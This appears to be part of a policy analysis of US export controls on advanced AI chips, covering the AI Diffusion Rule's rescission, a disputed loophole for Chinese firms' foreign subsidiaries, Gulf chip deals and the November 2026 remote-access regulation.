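The requirement originally covered all advanced AI chips and was in section 744.23 of the EAR. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips into section 742.6, making it part of the new worldwide license requirement. The move made no difference while BIS planned to enforce the worldwide requirement, but once BIS said it would not, companies could ask whether the older requirement had also lapsed.

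If Commerce's action in May 2025 lifted the license requirement for the most powerful chips, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore would, perversely, have needed a license for less powerful chips but not for Nvidia's best. The requirement for less powerful chips would have survived because it had stayed in its old section of the export regulations.

"The floodgates have quietly opened", an anonymous memo dated May 29, argued that this was now the law. People outside the administration wrote it, according to Hawkins in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*, a Bloomberg report from June 5. The memo said that, in effect, US rules no longer stopped Chinese companies from getting the best AI chips. It also alleged, without giving evidence, that BIS had confirmed the loophole to a company in a written advisory opinion that spring. A BIS official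 called the allegation false. Asked whether BIS had confirmed the loophole in any other written communication, the official said the agency was reviewing its records.

In guidance published on Sunday, May 31, BIS said it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for the most powerful chips, now under section 742.6. That requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the non-enforcement policy did not cover buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.

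Officials disagreed about whether this had always been true. The BIS official told Hawkins that the loophole had never existed and that any company that shipped such chips without a license had broken the law. Others in the administration believed the May 2025 decisions had made the shipments legal until that Sunday. Lawyers interviewed in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) saw the guidance as more of a clarification than a new restriction.

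BIS has the better legal argument. The AI Diffusion Rule was still in force, as GAO had found less than three weeks earlier, and it required a license for these sales. No one had taken the non-enforcement policy completely literally, either. The rule had also replaced the older license requirements for shipments to China and much of the Middle East, yet everyone agreed that BIS would keep enforcing controls on the 45 countries those requirements had covered.

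BIS's account of what it had told companies is less convincing. In May 2025 it said officials would not enforce the rule and listed no exceptions. A year later it described this as a decision not to enforce the rule's "new compliance requirements", which is narrower. In its anti-diversion guidance, also from May 2025, BIS told sellers to check where a customer's ultimate parent had its headquarters, but its suggested wording for telling customers about license requirements mentioned only shipments to certain countries. A seller could reasonably have concluded that a Chinese parent was a warning sign but not, by itself, a reason to apply for a license.

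That ambiguity could matter if BIS tried to punish past sales. The law firm Hogan Lovells warned in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* that BIS could enforce the requirement "moving forward" on a strict liability basis, meaning it would not have to prove that a seller knew it was breaking the law.

### How many chips went to the subsidiaries

Nobody has established that any company used the loophole. Freifeld and Potkin reported for Reuters on May 31 that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said Chinese companies had been buying the chips, "very likely at scale". An unnamed chip industry source told them that hundreds of thousands had been exported. Even 200,000 would be four times a middle-group country's basic cap on H100s through 2027. But the estimate comes from one person, with no explanation of how they reached it, and Hawkins found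 it unclear whether any such sales had happened.

The loophole could not have applied to chips that Nvidia shipped itself. The Commerce Department had imposed a separate license requirement on the company by letter, an Nvidia official told Freifeld and Potkin. The loophole could have applied to the companies that build Nvidia's chips into servers, which is how most buyers receive them. An Nvidia spokesperson said these partners had always acted as though there was no loophole. Some companies did apply for licenses to ship chips to the Chinese technology company Alibaba in Malaysia. On June 17, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the May guidance covered servers as well as the chips inside them.

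One provision of that guidance suggests BIS thought some chips might already have arrived. It allowed legitimate data center operators to keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". Without this assurance, General Prohibition 10 might have barred them from running chips they knew had been exported illegally.

Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) exaggerated how long the uncertainty had lasted. It referred to a gap of nearly 18 months, but the guidance came just over a year after the non-enforcement announcement. The article also quotes BIS as telling companies that they "must continue to obtain an export license", but those words are not in the guidance. The closest wording there is that exporters "should continue to seek BIS licenses".

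### Chips made for front companies

The memo described a second loophole, which the May 31 guidance did not directly address. In 2024, it emerged that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made large numbers of AI chips for a company that passed them to Huawei. BIS responded in January 2025 with a separate regulation, the foundry due diligence rule. The rule required chip factories to presume that any advanced chip they made for a customer needed an export license, unless they completed certain checks.

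The presumption that a chip is advanced matters only if the shipment requires a license. The AI Diffusion Rule imposed a license requirement for every country. Without that rule, a factory could treat a chip as advanced and still ship it without a license to a little-known company in a country outside the older controls. The ultimate-parent requirement would cover a declared Chinese subsidiary but could miss a front company that hides its parent.

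Saif Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, told Hawkins that the AI Diffusion Rule had provided the "crucial legal hook" for the foundry rule. The BIS official denied that this loophole existed and said the agency had not rescinded any part of the foundry rule. That does not answer Khan's point that non-enforcement had made the rule ineffective while leaving its text intact.

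Warren made the same point in a July letter described in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), writing that BIS had recreated the conditions that let Huawei obtain the chips. She complained that Kessler had not confirmed whether BIS was enforcing the worldwide license requirement for such shipments. She also used her powers under the export control statute to demand the agency's records by August 7.

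## What replaced the rule, from the Gulf chip deals to the November 2026 regulation

On May 13, 2025, the day BIS announced the rescission, President Trump arrived in Riyadh to begin a tour of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. American companies announced very large chip sales there that week. Because of the timing, some people claimed that the administration had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule to make those sales possible.

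### The Gulf chip deals

In Riyadh, Nvidia said it would supply 18,000 of its GB300 Blackwell chips to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, with several hundred thousand chips to follow over five years. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced a five-gigawatt data center campus that the Emirati company G42 would build. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least through 2027. About 100,000 a year would go to G42, and the rest to American companies operating in the country.

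The licenses came later and covered far fewer chips. Microsoft said that in September 2025 it received licenses to ship its Emirati data centers GB300s with the combined computing power of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each, or the equivalent. That was about a third of what the preliminary agreement would have given G42 each year.

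The AI Diffusion Rule would have been a serious obstacle to the Emirati plan. A GB300 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so 35,000 of them would have exceeded the basic cap of about 50,000 H100s for a whole country through 2027. A national authorization would have raised G42's allowance to about 320,000 H100s in 2027, but 100,000 GB300s a year for three years would equal more than 600,000 H100s. The 7% limit for any one country outside the allied group would also have constrained the American companies, which together would have needed the equivalent of about 5.7 million such chips worldwide to put 400,000 in the Emirates (400,000 ÷ 0.07).

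### Timing and motive

The administration therefore had a reason to remove the caps before completing the Gulf deals. But the date of the announcement is weak evidence that it acted for this reason. BIS had set the May 15 compliance date in January, so officials who wanted to spare companies the new requirements had to act by then, regardless of the president's travel plans.

The objections also predated the trip. Oracle and Nvidia had attacked the rule in January, and in February Microsoft used Poland as its main example of a harmed customer. Reuters reported on April 29 that officials were considering replacing the country tiers with agreements between governments, and by May 7 BIS had confirmed that it would replace the rule.

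Gulf chip sales were clearly part of the administration's thinking. The May 13 press release does not mention the Gulf, but David Sacks criticized the rule in Riyadh and later defended chip sales to the Emirates. The deals may have strengthened the administration's resolve, but given the earlier objections to the rule, it would probably have abandoned it without them.

### What changed for Gulf buyers

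The rescission removed the prospect of country caps and of limits on how much computing power American companies could place in the Gulf. Exporters still needed a license to ship advanced chips there, because BIS kept enforcing the 2023 requirement for Country Group D:4, which includes all three countries on Trump's tour.

Morrison Foerster explained that the November 2026 regulation restored the earlier license requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the regulation in question, describes its five new countries as an addition to "the current license requirements".

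The Biden administration had also licensed chip exports to the Emirates, and Microsoft said it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there under those licenses. In 2025, the Trump administration became able to approve much larger quantities without first working around a published formula. It could still refuse a sale or attach conditions, so it kept much of the bargaining power that the caps were meant to provide.

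### Eighteen months without a replacement

When BIS confirmed its plans in May 2025, it promised a much simpler rule. The administration never published the framework of government agreements that officials had discussed that spring.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips going to China and Macau with case-by-case review. This made some direct sales to China easier to approve but did not settle the rules for the rest of the world.

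A broader draft reached the White House for review in late February. It was titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", after the White House's July 2025 AI strategy. In early March, Reuters reported that officials were debating whether to make the largest exports conditional on foreign investment in American data centers or on security guarantees. Such conditions would have kept the bargaining element of the AI Diffusion Rule, with the terms left to negotiation. Commerce withdrew the draft in mid-March.

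The eventual regulation had a narrower purpose. The Information reported in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* that it was meant to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips through data centers in other countries, and that it could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. By then the department faced questions about Megaspeed International, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before BIS released the regulation, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

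### Licenses for remote access

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could usually rent them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 BIS advisory opinion that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014, and its May 2025 guidance made only a narrow exception for certain military uses.

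The new regulation drops the military test. A seller now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will supply a "significant" volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. At the price Anthropic used in 2025, those chips would cost about $18 million. A Chinese startup could still rent a few hundred H100s abroad, but a company training one of the most advanced models would need several times the threshold.

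According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also applies the limit to the combined computing power of "linked" data centers, meaning those networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Two linked data centers that each rented 400 H100s to Chinese companies would together exceed the limit, though neither would alone.

A data center operator may also need a license after its chips have arrived. If a data center in Thailand bought its chips to serve European customers and later rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, its operator would need a license. Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". That wording leaves some doubt about the penalty for continuing to run chips that arrived legally. Morrison Foerster called the regulation's claims about the legal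 status of earlier arrangements "significant but contestable".

The control depends on where the customer or its parent has its headquarters. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, misleadingly described it as covering data centers in arms-embargoed countries. The license is for supplying the chips or changing their use, so AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, was also misleading in saying that the rule treats remote access as an export. Wiley concluded that the regulation narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

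BIS will review applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because it did not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption matters commercially because large Chinese retail and social media companies run such systems abroad. It would probably not cover a chatbot that answers shoppers' questions, so companies that rent out chips will have to find out what their customers use them for.

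### Five more countries

The regulation also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in these countries without this license if the seller files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exclusion does not cover the remote-access requirement, so Oracle could fill a data center in Malaysia without a license under the country rule but would need one to supply more than 12 million TPP from that site to Chinese customers.

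Local companies are worse off in one respect than they would have been under the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule would have let a Malaysian university buy up to 1,700 H100s a year without a license. The new regulation removed this exception along with the caps, so the university now needs a license for a much smaller order. An American cloud company operating in Malaysia, which would have had to stay within the 7% limit, now only has to ensure that its supplier reports the shipments.

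### What BIS repealed and what it kept

On November 19, 2026, BIS formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement and most of its other provisions. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, lists the deletions, which include the exception for allies, the small-order exception, the limits on validated data centers, and every control on model weights, along with the definition of the term.

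Morrison Foerster identified two important provisions that survived. One is Advanced Compute Manufacturing, a license exception for chips moving between the companies that design, make and package them. The other is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which applies the EAR to chips made abroad with American technology, whatever their destination. Without that scope, BIS would have had difficulty applying its new license requirements to a chip that a Taiwanese factory shipped straight to Malaysia.

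The regulation also treats the 2023 requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries as existing law. This supports BIS's position in the dispute that began in May 2026 and leaves little doubt that the requirement applies to future sales, but it does not settle whether companies broke the law by selling to those subsidiaries earlier.

The status of the foundry due diligence rule is less clear. For designers in places that face a license requirement, BIS gave chip factories and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the presumption that a customer's chip is advanced. But the worldwide license requirement, which Saif Khan had called the rule's legal hook, no longer exists, so a front company in a country with no license requirement could still be hard to catch.

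| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Regulation of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries covered | Every country, with a license exception for buyers from 18 allies | The 45 countries covered since 2023, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| Quantity limits | 790 million TPP for each middle-group country for 2025–2027, and separate limits for validated companies | No national caps |
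| Model weights | License for closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations | No license requirement |
| Remote access | Conditions on renting out chips received under certain exceptions and authorizations | License for chips in any data center supplying more than 12 million TPP to companies from D:5 countries or Macau |

The new regulation is much less restrictive for most countries in the old middle group. A Polish company can buy 20,000 H100s without a license unless its ownership or customers bring it under the controls on China.

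### How companies and governments responded

The first reported effects were in Southeast Asia. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the regulation appeared. Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold. This pause may reflect uncertainty in the first weeks more than lasting losses, since companies can apply for licenses and American buyers are largely exempt from the country requirement.

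SemiAnalysis also estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of cooling and networking, that would be about a million H100s. The smuggling cases that Anthropic cited in 2025 involved thousands of chips. If the estimate is roughly right, diversion was far more extensive than the public cases had suggested. The summary includes no method for checking the estimate.

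Gayed welcomed the regulation as "one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy" and emphasized its advantages for American companies. His description fits the repeal, but not the new requirements in Malaysia or the remote-access control.

Singapore's government defended its reputation without openly opposing the United States. A spokesperson called the country a "trusted international business hub" (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). Two ministries said they were studying the measure and talking to affected companies and American officials (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use AI chips and promised firm action against any that evaded export controls (Tham, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI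 chip use*, 2026).

Some of the criticism in Washington was about who wrote the regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the text and directed the work. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The attribution suggests that BIS wanted to distance itself from the regulation or that other officials wanted credit for it, but neither explanation is established.

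### Whether this was the promised replacement

With the November 2026 regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept one of its two May 2025 promises, to formalize the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule. The regulation is harder to call the replacement that BIS also promised. In its press release, BIS presents the regulation as a measure against remote access and does not mention the AI Diffusion Rule. The repeal comes last in the regulation's text, after the remote-access control, the five countries and the changes for chip factories.

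The November 2026 regulation, like the Diffusion Rule, is meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining American computing power through third countries, and it deals with rented chips more directly. But it has no general system for deciding how much computing power other countries may have, and no published way for a government to earn better access for its companies. The administration instead decides large Gulf sales through individual licenses.

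The November 2026 regulation is simpler for a buyer in Warsaw, who no longer faces a cap, but more complicated for a data center in Singapore, which must investigate who owns its customers and add up the computing power it rents to them. Countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. This resembles the country ranking that the administration criticized in 2025, except that officials can change a country's position case by case.

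Agreements between governments may still follow. On November 18, a day before the regulation took effect, CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reported that Singapore and the United States would work on arrangements for Singapore's continued "trusted access" to advanced American technology.
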